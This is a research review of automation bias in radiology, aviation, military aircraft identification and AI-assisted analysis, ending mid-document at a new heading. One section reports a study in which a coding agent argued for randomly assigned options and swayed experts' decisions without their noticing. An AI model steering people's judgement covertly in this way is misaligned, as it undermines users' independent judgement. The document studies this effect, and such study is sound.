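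Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, compared how often radiologists missed cancers in a working clinic and in a laboratory. Over nine months they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of 14 radiologists, which raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. Nine months later, six of the same radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours, where half of the cases had cancer. These six missed 12% of the cancers in the laboratory, whereas the radiologists in the clinic had missed 30% of the same cancers. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six laboratory readers, and each of the other eight was found by at least one.

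Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the two conditions differed in more than the number of cancers. They argue that motivation cannot explain the result, because radiologists should try harder for patients they believe to be real than in an obvious experiment. Other differences, such as interruptions or tiredness in the clinic, could still explain it. But for predicting misses at work, the cause matters less than the size of the gap, and a test with the right experts and images produced a miss rate less than half of that in the clinic.

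The extra misses may have come from the radiologists demanding stronger evidence when fewer cases were diseased, rather than from seeing less well. In an earlier laboratory study, Gur and colleagues found that the share of diseased cases did not change how well readers could tell diseased cases from healthy ones overall. Demanding stronger evidence also leads to fewer false alarms, and Evans and colleagues did record fewer in the clinic (20% against 27%), though that difference could be due to chance. Such caution is usually reasonable, but it becomes a problem when a miss is far worse than a false alarm.

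### When the aid misses the cancer

In Alberdi and colleagues' experiment, readers did this kind of search with a decision aid that marks areas of a mammogram that deserve a closer look. The aid can miss a cancer by marking only the wrong places or by marking nothing. Twenty readers went through the 60 cases with the aid's marks and recommended further tests for only 52% of the cancers. Because this was so low, the researchers suspected the cases might be hard and asked 19 other readers to go through them without the aid. Of the cancers in cases where the aid had placed no mark, readers without it detected 46% and readers with it detected 21%.

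The researchers could not assign readers to groups at random, because they planned the second group only after seeing the first group's results. The groups had similar experience, but 12 of the 20 readers with the aid were radiologists, compared with 6 of the 19 without it, so a difference in qualifications would more likely have helped the group with the aid. Even without the aid, readers missed more than half of these cancers, which suggests that people and machine often fail on the same difficult cases. Multiplying their separate miss rates would therefore give far too low an estimate of how often both fail.

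The aid missed two thirds of the cancers in this set, compared with about a third in the original trial. If readers had noticed, they might have stopped relying on it. Alberdi and colleagues tried to prevent them from noticing by keeping the size of the set, the number of correctly marked cancers and the rate of false marks close to what the readers had seen before. The aid's misses may have been so misleading because it also marked 73% of the healthy cases in the set, which made a mammogram without marks look especially safe.

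The 21% probably still overstates how well the readers would do in practice, because half of the cases they read were cancers, and both Wolfe's experiments and the clinic study suggest that people miss a larger share of cancers when cancers are rare. But nobody has shown that the effect of rarity and the effect of the aid add together.

### Better machines, worse rescues

If rare failures are harder to catch, improving a machine can increase the share of failures that users miss while reducing errors per decision. Suppose a machine fails in 12 of every 100 decisions and its users miss half of the failures, making 6 errors per 100 decisions. If an improved version fails once in 1,000 decisions and its users miss every failure, they no longer provide any safeguard, but they make only 0.1 errors per 100 decisions, one-sixtieth of the earlier rate.

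Skitka's flight task allows a rough estimate of how unreliable an aid can be before it does more harm than good. The estimate that follows is a new calculation from her averages, not one of her published results. It concerns an aid that sometimes misses events but never gives wrong directives. On the 88 events that the aid announced correctly, students with the aid responded correctly 94.4% of the time and students without it 81.6%, so the aid added 12.7 percentage points before rounding. On the six events that it failed to announce, the figures were 59% with the aid and 97% without it, a loss of 37.7 points. If m is the share of events that the aid misses, it breaks even when:

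(1 − m) × 12.7 = m × 37.7

This gives m = 0.25. The aid pays as long as it misses fewer than about a quarter of events.

This figure is somewhat too strict, because Skitka's lenient scoring of the unannounced events may partly explain why unaided students seemed to do so well on them. If the students had scored only 81.6% on those events too, the break-even point would be 36%.

A larger uncertainty is that the calculation assumes people behave the same however reliable the aid is. Students whose aid missed a quarter of all events would surely watch the gauges more closely, and students whose aid missed one in 1,000 would probably watch them less. At worst, people would miss every event the aid didn't announce. The loss would then be 97 points instead of 37.7, but the aid would still help overall if it missed fewer than about 12% of events, so a very reliable aid would help however little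 its users checked.

They pass it only because it counts all errors equally. Overlooking one gauge during a routine flight is a nuisance, but an event the automation misses may be the start of an accident. If missing an unannounced event is k times as bad as an error on an ordinary one, the right-hand side of the equation is multiplied by k, and the break-even point falls quickly as k grows.

| How much worse it is to miss an unannounced event (k) | Break-even if users catch 59% of these events | Break-even if users catch none |
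|---|---|---|
| Equally bad | 25% (1 in 4) | 12% (1 in 9) |
| 10 times as bad | 3.3% (1 in 31) | 1.3% (1 in 77) |
| 100 times as bad | 0.34% (1 in 300) | 0.13% (1 in 760) |

In the bottom row, an aid that misses one event in 500 is worth having if its users behave like Skitka's students, but harmful if they have stopped looking altogether. Its value now depends on how often users err when the aid fails, which hardly mattered when all errors were treated as equally serious. These numbers come from students using a joystick, but anyone who installs an aid for emergencies has to make the same calculation and needs to know that error rate for their own staff.

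### Planting failures in live work

Ordinary records rarely show how often automation fails in use. When a machine and its user both miss something, people often never find out, or find out only years later. One solution is to plant cases with known answers among the real ones.

Some airports already use software that adds fictional weapons and other prohibited items to X-ray images of passengers' luggage. *Gamification in Automated Air Traffic Control* (Badea, de Rooij and colleagues, 2025) describes this technique, which is called threat image projection. Screeners learn that an item is fictional only after they have identified it. The airport knows about every fictional item, so it can count the ones that screeners miss.

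Airports also use the technique to keep screeners alert, and Badea and colleagues cite research in which it improved detection. But planting targets makes them less rare, which changes the behaviour being measured. The measurements still hold if the airport runs the projection permanently, because screeners then always work under the conditions in which they were tested. A brief test would overstate how well they detect threats in the months without it. Badea and colleagues also raise the ethical concerns that screeners cannot opt out, that the fictional threats may cause them stress, and that repeated false threats could dull their response to a real one.

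Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals could use their method as a routine audit. They gave the planted mammograms fictitious names and records, and a radiologist learned that a case was planted only when trying to file a final abnormal report. None of the radiologists reported recognising one. The method is slow, though, because planting 50 cancers took nine months. Radiologists missed 15 of them, or 30%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 44%.

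Planting weapons and tumours shows how often people miss a target, but does not measure automation bias. To measure that, a clinic would have to plant cancers that its aid leaves unmarked and have similar readers examine the same images without the aid. This would repeat Alberdi and colleagues' comparison with cancers appearing as often as they do in real work.

Planting fictional cases suits jobs in which responding to one harms nobody. A screener who stops a bag with a fictional gun in it loses a minute, and no real patient is alarmed when a radiologist recalls a fictitious one. In air traffic control, however, a controller who mistook a fictional flight for a real one might turn a real aircraft to avoid it. Badea and colleagues tested fictional flights in a simulation, colouring them blue to prevent this confusion. Participants steered the fictional flights by hand while supervising automation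 that controlled the real traffic. They reported better concentration and less boredom, but some found the extra flights distracting. Because the flights were visibly marked, they could not test whether a controller would notice an ordinary-looking aircraft that the automation had overlooked.

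## Students, the public and trained professionals

The participants in Skitka's flight task were undergraduates, whereas the people who judge a machine's advice in a crisis are likely to be military officers, air traffic controllers or plant operators. An experiment with one kind of participant cannot show whether this difference matters. Researchers made one of the more useful comparisons by giving a survey on identifying military aircraft first to the general public and later to future army officers.

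### Nine thousand adults

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Sweden, Russia, China, Japan, South Korea and Australia. The samples represented all adults, except in Russia and China, where they covered only people in cities. Participants used the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail to decide whether an aeroplane belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, they had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten more aircraft, which were partly hidden. The last five were harder.

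After most answers, participants received a recommendation from a "team member", which was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. Horowitz and Kahn described this adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still undergoing testing. They randomly varied whether the advice was right, and measured how often participants changed their answers.

Switching answers after advice from the AI measures reliance, which is broader than automation bias because someone who switches may be correcting a mistake. How often people switched depended on their background in AI, an index that combined a short quiz, exposure to the subject, and experience with programming and AI tools. With other factors held at their averages, people with the least background switched 20% of the time, those with a moderate background 25%, and those with the most 16%. Horowitz and Kahn explain this as a version of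 the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how much they understand. In their account, people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, people who know a little trust it too much, and people who know a lot can tell when to question it.

The top of this curve is based on few people. Three quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31 on an index from 0 to 1, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions correctly. A lower switching rate is also not necessarily better. More direct evidence that background helped comes from participants who had done badly in the practice rounds. The share of their switches that led to the right answer rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased.

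Skill at the task also mattered. Participants who got every practice round wrong switched after more than 25% of the AI's recommendations, compared with 18% for those with a perfect practice score. But the average participant identified only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly, barely more than the 2.5 expected from guessing.

Horowitz and Kahn justified surveying the public partly by citing the political scientists Joshua Kertzer and Jonathan Renshon, who argue that the public is often a good proxy for elites when theory gives no reason to expect their preferences to differ. They saw no such reason here, since leaders did not yet have decades of experience with AI in foreign policy. They also pointed out that fairly junior personnel, not White House officials, identify aircraft, and assumed that these personnel would do the task much as the public does.

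The argument from preferences only weakly supports an experiment on automation bias. A minister and a voter may agree about when to use force but differ in how well they can check a machine's output. The assumption about junior personnel is more relevant and can be tested.

### West Point cadets

For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with the 702 participants in the nine-country survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. To measure commission errors, they counted how often participants gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one, using only the easier trials, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice themselves. Cadets made this error in 3.9% of the trials with AI advice, and the comparison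 group in 9.0%.

Both percentages are low partly because they include trials in which the AI was right. Participants received AI advice in four of the survey's nine conditions, so 236 cadets with five easy trials each would have had about 524 trials with AI advice. The actual number was 516, which suggests that Kahn and colleagues divided by all of these trials. The advice was wrong in roughly half of them. The percentages in the table are estimates that include only that half in the denominator.

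| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Easy trials with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Times participants switched to the AI's wrong answer | 20 | 143 |
| Errors as a share of all these trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Trials in which the advice was wrong (half of the total) | about 258 | about 796 |
| Errors as a share of trials with wrong advice | about 8% | about 18% |

Kahn and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to the trials with wrong advice, adjusting for age, sex, practice score, trust in AI and background in AI. It gave almost the same error rates, 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. These rates apply to cases where the AI is wrong, whereas the 3.9% applies only to an AI that is wrong half the time.

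Even the higher figures include trials in which participants could not make the error. With only two possible answers, wrong advice contradicted only participants whose first answer was right. In the practice rounds, cadets were right 77% of the time and the public 52%. If each group did as well in the easy trials as in practice, cadets gave up about 10% of the right answers that the AI contradicted, and the public about 35%. These are rough estimates, because the practice rounds had no time limit, but they suggest the gap between the groups was wider than the published percentages show.

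The results for algorithm aversion have a similar problem. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%, and conclude that the two groups were about equally averse. But these percentages are again out of 516 and 1,592 trials, and the advice was correct in only about half of them, so participants kept their first answer in roughly nine out of ten trials with correct advice. Many had probably already given the right answer and were agreeing with the AI rather than rejecting its advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer. The similar percentages therefore do not show that the groups were equally averse.

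### Why the cadets did better

The cadets' lower error rate could come from their training, from their skill at recognising aircraft, or from other differences between the groups. Skill matters because it changes what a sensible person would do. Suppose that a participant is right with probability a and the adviser with probability r, that their mistakes are independent, and that friendly and enemy aircraft are equally common. When the two disagree, the participant should switch if:

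r > a

People should switch to an adviser's answer only when the adviser is more likely to be right than they are. Almost any competent adviser meets that standard for someone who is right 52% of the time, but fewer do for someone who is right 77% of the time. The advice in this survey was right only about half the time, but participants were not told this and were sometimes told that the AI had been extensively tested. Many members of the public who followed wrong advice may therefore have been replacing a guess with an answer from what looked like a better source.

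Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, and the difference between the groups remained. But five practice rounds are a very rough test of skill. A participant who guesses every time has an even chance of getting at least three right, so the adjustment probably misses much of the difference in skill.

The evidence that education about AI protected the cadets is also mixed. All cadets learn about AI at West Point, and they scored higher than the public on the index of AI background (0.41 against 0.25) and were more doubtful that AI is more accurate than people. When the survey described an adviser as thoroughly tested, cadets switched nearly twice as often as when it described the adviser as still undergoing testing. The description made almost no difference to the public, so the cadets' trust seems better calibrated. Yet in the statistical model, only membership of the West Point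 group predicted who would follow wrong advice, while background in AI and trust in AI did not.

The cadets differed from the public sample in many other ways. They all attended one American academy and took the survey for a small amount of course credit, while polling firms recruited the public sample from nine countries. Participants who score close to chance after unhurried practice with feedback may not have been trying very hard. The public also took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets. Kahn and colleagues argue that this gap does not matter, because recognising an aircraft does not depend on knowing about technology and the average person still knows little about AI. But people who have used chatbots may have learned that AI systems make confident mistakes, so a public sample from 2025 might have been warier.

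The comparison is still evidence against the assumption that operators would do this task much as the public does. Cadets were much better at it before they received any advice, and they were less likely to abandon a correct answer afterwards. Whatever the reason, the public's error rate would have been a poor predictor of the cadets' error rate.

### From cadets to officers at war

Applying the cadets' results to officers in combat requires further extrapolation. The cadets spent a median of 12 minutes on the survey, their mistakes harmed nobody, and they had no previous experience with the AI that advised them. They were volunteers from a compulsory course, and 45% of those invited completed the survey. Officers who approve real strikes are usually older, and some will have used the same system for years. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that older officers, sergeants and members of other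 services could be more or less prone to automation bias than cadets.

The survey's design probably made the cadets look better than they would in practice. All participants had to give their own answer before they saw the AI's, so they had to look at the aircraft first. The survey could therefore detect people who looked at the aircraft and followed the AI anyway, but not people who followed the AI instead of looking. In practice, a soldier whose screen already labels an aircraft as hostile may never study its wings and tail.

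The survey also could not measure omission errors, because participants who received no advice had no opportunity to change their answers. Such errors may be at least as important in war. Kahn and colleagues cite reporting that US forces extensively used the Maven Smart System, software that helps identify targets, in the war against Iran. It reportedly took minutes to give senior commanders information that used to take hours or days. An officer who works from information that software has selected may not know what it has left out.

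Kahn and colleagues add that armed forces could create the same problem by instructing personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. An officer who follows such an instruction may accept wrong advice even if they are personally sceptical. In that case, the error comes from the instruction, which an experiment on individuals does not test.

The survey therefore suggests that people who are good at a task and have looked at the evidence themselves are probably less likely to give up a right answer because a machine disagrees. It is weaker evidence of how often people do so, and it gives no good reason to expect that officers in combat will follow wrong advice 8% of the time.

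### Professionals at their own work

Professional skill does not remove automation bias. Nearly all the airline pilots in the simulated flight shut down a healthy engine, and mammogram readers with a decision aid missed more of the cancers it left unmarked than readers without the aid did. Neither experiment included untrained people, so they cannot show whether training reduced the bias.

They also leave open whether professionals follow a machine more readily than a colleague. In the aircraft survey, cadets switched about as often for a human analyst as for an AI. An experiment with teachers in Greece addressed the question more directly. According to Monash University's *AI blind spot*, Sofoklis Goulas, Rigissa Megalokonomou and Panagiotis Sotirakopoulos showed teachers the same student work with a deliberately wrong grade, telling some that a fellow teacher had assigned it and others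 that an AI had.

When the wrong grade was too harsh, the teachers' revised grades ended up 22% further from the correct mark if they believed it came from an AI rather than a colleague. When the wrong grade was too generous, the label made no detectable difference. The teachers were doing a familiar job with all the evidence in front of them, and some still deferred more to the AI. But the effect depended on the direction of the mistake, so it doesn't show that professionals always favour a machine over a person.

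### Experts and judgement calls

A teacher can compare a grade with a marking scheme, and a cadet can compare an aircraft with a guide, but many expert decisions have no such standard. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes a common assumption that an AI agent writes the code and runs the numbers, while the expert decides what to measure and how to interpret ambiguous evidence.

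Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, tested this assumption with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies cause and effect. The practitioners worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to analyse data from a fictional farming cooperative. They had to recommend whether the cooperative should close an advisory service or extend it to all its farms. Before doing so, they made four decisions about the analysis, such as how to measure productivity and which farms to include.

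Each decision had two defensible options, and a coin toss determined which one the agent favoured. The participants did not know this. The agent made the best honest case for its option. The researchers had told it to change position if the evidence contradicted that option, according to *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, a Romanian news report from Mediafax.

Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time. Without the agent's influence, they would have done so about half the time, since the coin tosses were unrelated to the options' merits. Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*, a Ukrainian report, gives the rate for each decision. The rates ranged from 81% for which farms to cover to 92% for the measure of productivity, so the influence was not limited to one obscure technical choice.

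Both options were reasonable, so a participant who accepted a good argument made no mistake. The 86% is therefore not an error rate and is not comparable with the 65% of wrong directives that Skitka's students followed. The trial shows how much the agent influenced the analysis, but not whether these experts would have noticed bad advice.

Some participants had taken a side before the agent argued for its option. Mediafax reports that they changed their choice in 60% of cases when the agent disagreed with them, and in 6% when it agreed. The 60% figure is much higher than the rough estimate of 10% for cadets whose right answers the AI contradicted, most likely because the tasks differed. The cadets received a one-word verdict that they could check against what they had seen, while the practitioners heard a reasoned argument about a question that their data could not settle. The practitioners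 also relied on the agent for much of the work. The two experiments are very different, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it would be risky to assume that people who resist a one-word verdict will also resist a reasoned argument.

The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. Mediafax reports that 54% of participants recommended extending the service when the agent favoured extending it, compared with 36% when it did not. This effect fell just short of statistical significance in the main analysis. By that stage participants had an estimate of the service's benefits, and the cooperative's board had said how large a benefit it required, so they had something to check the agent's advice against.

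However, the earlier decisions had shaped that estimate. In an exploratory analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or close the service from the agent's assigned preferences alone, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. A commander who reviews only the final recommendation could likewise judge it carefully against figures that already depend on choices an AI made or encouraged.

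Asking the practitioners afterwards would not have revealed much of the agent's influence. Unlike the pilots who remembered signs of a fire that had never appeared, they were mostly correct about what they had decided. Yet over half felt that the recommendation owed more to their own judgement than to the agent. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated arguments that the agent had made, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

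Research experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence, according to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report. But with only 50 participants, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect of experience. It also had no beginners for comparison, so it cannot show that experts are as easy to influence as students.

The agent appeared useful in other ways. Another 11 analysts chose to work without it, and six of them made serious methodological errors, compared with three of the 50 who used it. The 11 also took longer, with a median time of 90 minutes compared with 65. But they had less experience on average and had chosen their own group, so the agent may not have caused these differences.

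An agent's influence may well be weaker outside the trial. Obozrevatel reports that the researchers had strengthened the agent's preferences to measure their effect, and they tested only one task. The researchers suggest that agents should present the best arguments for both sides, or ask for the user's view before giving their own. Asking first may not be enough, given how many participants abandoned their own view.

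Both kinds of decision are likely to arise in a crisis. A trained observer can check whether an aircraft has a tapered wing. It may remain uncertain whether a neighbouring country's troop movements are an exercise or preparations for an attack until it is too late to matter, and an analyst who hears a persuasive case for one interpretation may have no comparable feature to check.

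## Whether higher stakes reduce automation bias

Skitka's students lost nothing by following bad advice. People might check a machine more carefully if a mistake could lose them money or their job, or kill somebody. If so, experiments with nothing at risk would exaggerate automation bias in emergencies. Researchers have tested this by raising the stakes in different ways. Some describe serious consequences to people answering questions on paper. Others pay for right answers and charge for wrong ones, or tell participants that they will have to justify what they did. A few create apparent physical danger, for example with simulated fires. Descriptions, payments and demands for justification are much milder than danger, but they are easier to control, so they are a good way to study how stakes change behaviour.

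### Why stakes could work in either direction

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, model a person who can either accept an AI's answer or work the problem out alone. The AI is right with probability P_AI and the person with probability P_H. A right answer earns a reward γ, a wrong answer costs a penalty β, and working the problem out costs an effort λ whatever the result. The expected value of accepting is P_AI × γ − (1 − P_AI) × β. The expected value of working it out has the same form, with P_H in place of P_AI, minus λ. The person does at least as well by accepting when:

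P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β)

Suppose avoiding the effort is worth 2 cents to the person, and the reward and the penalty are 10 cents each. The last term is 2/20, or 10 percentage points. Somebody who would be right 80% of the time should accept the answer of any AI that is right at least 70% of the time, because the extra accuracy is not worth the effort. If the reward and the penalty rise to a dollar each, the term shrinks to one percentage point, and the AI has to be right at least 79% of the time.

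In this model, higher stakes reduce only the reliance that comes from saving effort. They give people no reason to reject a machine that is more accurate than they are. In a crisis, higher stakes may not reduce even the effort-saving reliance, because the effort of checking can rise with the stakes. An operator with four other urgent tasks gives up more by stopping to read a gauge than one on a quiet shift. If λ, γ and β all rise tenfold, the last term stays the same.

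A serious emergency gives people more reason to check the machine but leaves them less attention for doing so. This matters because people in the complacency experiments missed failures mainly when they were busy with other tasks. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, drew the same conclusion from the wider research.

Stakes may also change what people believe about the machine and themselves. People who fear a disaster may be reluctant to trust a machine with the decision, which in the model means a lower estimate of P_AI. This would prevent some commission errors but would also lead to algorithm aversion when the machine was right. The same fear may make people doubt their own judgement, which would lower their estimate of P_H and push them towards the machine.

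### When obeying a false alarm is reasonable

With alarms, some wrong answers are usually worse than others, but the model weights them all equally. This difference affects what should count as an error.

Let p be the probability that an alarm is true. Let C_false be the added cost of acting on a false alarm, compared with ignoring it, and C_miss the added cost of ignoring a true alarm, compared with acting on it. Someone who always acts pays C_false whenever the alarm is false, so the expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × C_false. The expected cost of ignoring the alarm is p × C_miss. Acting is better when:

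(1 − p) × C_false < p × C_miss

Rearranging this gives:

p > C_false/(C_false + C_miss)

If a miss does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, acting on an alarm is better than ignoring it when the chance that it is true is above 1/(1 + 99), or 1%. Suppose that 2% of a system's alarms are true. Over 100 alarms, an operator who obeys them all acts on 98 false ones, which does 98 units of harm. An operator who ignores them all misses two true ones, which does 198 units. The first operator is right to obey, yet has an error rate given failure of 100%, because acting on any false alarm counts as an error.

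Obeying a false alarm therefore proves automation bias only if a researcher can show that better information was available and would have brought p below the threshold. For example, suppose 200 of 10,000 such alarms are true, and a gauge stays normal in 10% of real fires and 95% of false alarms. The gauge will be normal for 20 of the real fires and 9,310 of the false alarms, so the chance of a fire when the gauge is normal is about 0.2%. That is below the 1% threshold, so an operator who sees a normal gauge should ignore the alarm. Acting without looking at the gauge would be a mistake if there was time to look.

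If a worse gauge stays normal in 60% of real fires, a normal reading leaves a 1.3% chance of fire, and the operator should act on the alarm even though the gauge contradicts it. This would be a sensible response to a poor gauge and the great harm a missed fire would cause, though an observer might mistake it for the strong form of automation bias.

This problem did not arise in Skitka's flight task. Its gauges were always right, so p was zero whenever a gauge contradicted the aid, and following the aid could not be justified however serious a miss would have been. The engine-fire experiment is less clear-cut, because a pilot may reasonably want to shut down an engine that could be burning. But by the standard the pilots gave afterwards, they should have left it running.

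The threshold depends on how bad the two mistakes are relative to each other, so it stays the same if both become a thousand times worse. If acting wrongly is the worse mistake, as when an air-defence crew might shoot down an airliner, the threshold is high. If it is 99 times as bad as wrongly failing to act, the threshold is 99%. Knowing that the stakes are high in a crisis is therefore not enough to determine whether people should be quicker or slower to obey the machine.

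### Imagined consequences

Skitka's written scenarios show how people respond to described consequences. In the airliner scenario, where the computer and the gauges blamed different engines, the nearest airport was close by in half of the 18 choices and far away in the other half. Shutting down the wrong engine would be much more dangerous far from an airport. The 70 students went by the stated reliability of each source, and risk had no main effect on their choices.

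The students may still have cared about the risk. Both options were to shut down an engine, and either could be the wrong one, so a distant airport made both mistakes worse by the same amount. The better choice was to trust the more reliable source wherever the airport was. The students also had no more information to look for, since they could already see every reading and its reliability. If higher stakes work mainly by making people look for more information, this scenario could not have detected that effect.

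In the other two scenarios, only one source indicated a need for action, so the risks could be unequal. Skitka asked 69 students to imagine driving home late at night when either the car's computer or its gauges indicated that the engine was overheating, while the other indicated nothing wrong. The students chose whether to stop or keep driving. They tended to stop in a safe neighbourhood, whichever source indicated overheating, but had no clear preference in a dangerous one.

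The nuclear scenario varied the consequences of doing nothing. Sixty-one students imagined supervising a reactor that might be overheating. An emergency shutdown would cut off electricity to thousands of people for hours. In half of the choices, failing to shut down an overheating reactor could also release radioactivity that would harm people nearby. Students favoured a shutdown in both cases, but much more strongly when there was a danger to health. They followed the computer in about 68% of choices when it recommended a shutdown, and the gauges in about 69% when the gauges indicated one (percentages converted from Skitka's averages).

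The threshold rule would move them in these directions. The danger of stopping in a bad neighbourhood exists whether or not the engine is failing, so it makes obeying a false alarm more harmful and obeying a true one less worthwhile. Both changes raise the threshold. A possible release of radioactivity makes a miss worse, which lowers the threshold.

Skitka describes the preference for acting as a bias, because some students acted even when only the less reliable source called for it. Always siding with the more reliable source makes sense only when acting needlessly and failing to act when needed are about equally bad. Suppose that the computer is right 80% of the time and reports overheating, while the gauges are right 90% of the time and show nothing wrong. If their mistakes are independent and overheating had a 50% chance beforehand, the chance that the reactor is overheating is still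 31%, and few people would want a supervisor to keep it running at that risk. Overheating is rare, which would make the figure much lower, but the students had no information about how rare it was.

The scenarios therefore suggest that people take described risks into account, and that higher stakes can make them more willing to obey an alarm. They provide little evidence about whether the same people would check the alarm first. The students were also only predicting their own behaviour, and their predictions may be as unreliable as the airline pilots' were.

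### Paying for accuracy

Money gives mistakes a real cost, though a small one. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people in total. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. Some could consult a language model, and the researchers had chosen questions that this model almost always got wrong.

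No money depended on the answers in the first two experiments. Participants without the AI declined to answer 36% of the questions in one experiment and 44% in the other. Those who could ask the AI declined to answer 6% and 3%, respectively.

In the other three experiments, half the participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for saying they did not know. The table gives the results with and without these payments.

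| | "I don't know", without AI | "I don't know", with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI on request, no payments | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| AI on request, payment rule explained once | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| AI on request, no payments (repeat) | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| AI on request, reminder at every question | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| AI advice always shown, no payments | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
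| AI advice always shown, reminder at every question | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

The payments made people rely somewhat less on advice. When the rule appeared once at the start, participants asked for advice on an average of 4.93 of the six questions, compared with 5.44 without payments. With a reminder at every question, they asked on 4.53, compared with 5.27 without payments. In the last experiment nobody could avoid the advice, yet the share of correct answers still doubled with payments, from 7% to 14%, so some people must have read the advice and rejected it.

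Paid participants with the AI may have looked the answers up elsewhere; Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether they did. But paid participants without the AI had the same reason to look things up, and in the last two experiments they did no better than unpaid ones. It seems more likely that the payments led people to use what they already knew.

Most of the harm from the advice remained when participants were paid. In the last experiment, showing the advice reduced correct answers by 20 percentage points among unpaid participants, and payments recovered only seven of those points. Paid participants who saw the advice also said "I don't know" far less often than people who had never seen it. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that payments would increase "I don't know" answers less when the AI was available, but they found no significant difference of this kind in any of the three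 experiments.

The payment rule may explain why the money did so little. A right answer earned as much as a wrong one cost, so participants gained on average by answering whenever they had more than an even chance of being right. In the one experiment that measured confidence, the average rating was 73.5 out of 100 among paid participants with access to the AI and 37.7 among those without it. If these ratings roughly match how likely people thought they were to be right, most of those with the AI had too little doubt for the payments to give them a reason to withhold an answer. Raising both amounts to $100 would not have changed that, although it might have made people think harder before deciding how sure they were.

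Paid participants who could ask the AI badly misjudged their chances of being right. In the experiment with advice on request and a reminder at every question, they answered 16% of the questions correctly and about 76% incorrectly, and declined to answer 8%. With 10 cents gained for each right answer and 10 cents lost for each wrong one, that amounts to an average loss of about 36 cents over the six questions. Participants without the AI would have lost about 3 cents, and someone who declined every question would have lost nothing.

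Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people who relied on the AI cannot have been delegating sensibly, because its advice was usually wrong. But the participants had no obvious way of knowing that. They may well have found AI systems reliable on other questions about films, and they were given no information about this one's accuracy. Much of what the experiments measured was therefore reasonable reliance on a bad source rather than automation bias. The AI did, however, keep people from using knowledge they would otherwise have used. Across the three experiments, unpaid participants were right 27.5% of the time without the AI and 9.2% with it.

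The design also makes any drop in reliance look like an improvement, because the advice is nearly always wrong. A participant who simply dislikes machines scores as well as one who judges each answer on its merits. An experiment has to include good advice too in order to tell them apart.

Shaw and Nave's *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* included both. Across three experiments, 1,372 people solved reasoning problems adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have a tempting wrong answer that a little thought can correct. Hidden instructions made the AI assistant right on some problems and wrong on others. In the first experiment, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than without AI when the assistant was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. A later experiment added feedback and a payment for each correct answer. Participants did better overall, and accurate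 advice increased the benefit of the payments, but faulty advice still made people less accurate. These participants could have worked out the answers themselves, so their mistakes are closer to commission errors than those in the film quiz.

### Paying people to think for themselves

An employer could also reward independence directly. Holstein and colleagues tested this with 180 people who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images, each with an AI's suggestion and its level of confidence. One group earned 6 pence for every correct answer. A second earned 3 pence, plus another 3 if they had chosen to solve the image themselves. The third earned 3 pence, plus another 6 for solving an image themselves when the AI's confidence was low. The most anyone could earn was the same in all groups, so the experiment changed what people were paid for but not the size of the stakes.

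Both bonuses reduced reliance on the AI, but mostly on images where the AI usually did better than people. On those images, the share of suggestions that participants accepted outright fell from 73% to 30% with the general bonus and to 52% with the targeted one. On images where people did better, it fell only from 22% to 15% and 13%, respectively.

With the general bonus, participants chose to solve the image themselves but then gave the AI's answer 45% of the time, compared with 17% in the group without a bonus. Some may have simply agreed with the AI, but others said they did it for the money. Overall accuracy barely changed, at 64.3% without a bonus, 63.2% with the general bonus and 65.3% with the targeted one, although the targeted bonus raised accuracy from 50% to 57% on the images where people had the advantage.

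An organisation that counts how often its staff override a machine could likewise see more overrides, some made for show and some rejecting good advice. A bonus aimed at cases the machine handles badly worked better, but the organisation has to know which cases those are, and in an emergency the machine may give a wrong answer with high stated confidence.

### More effort, more reliance

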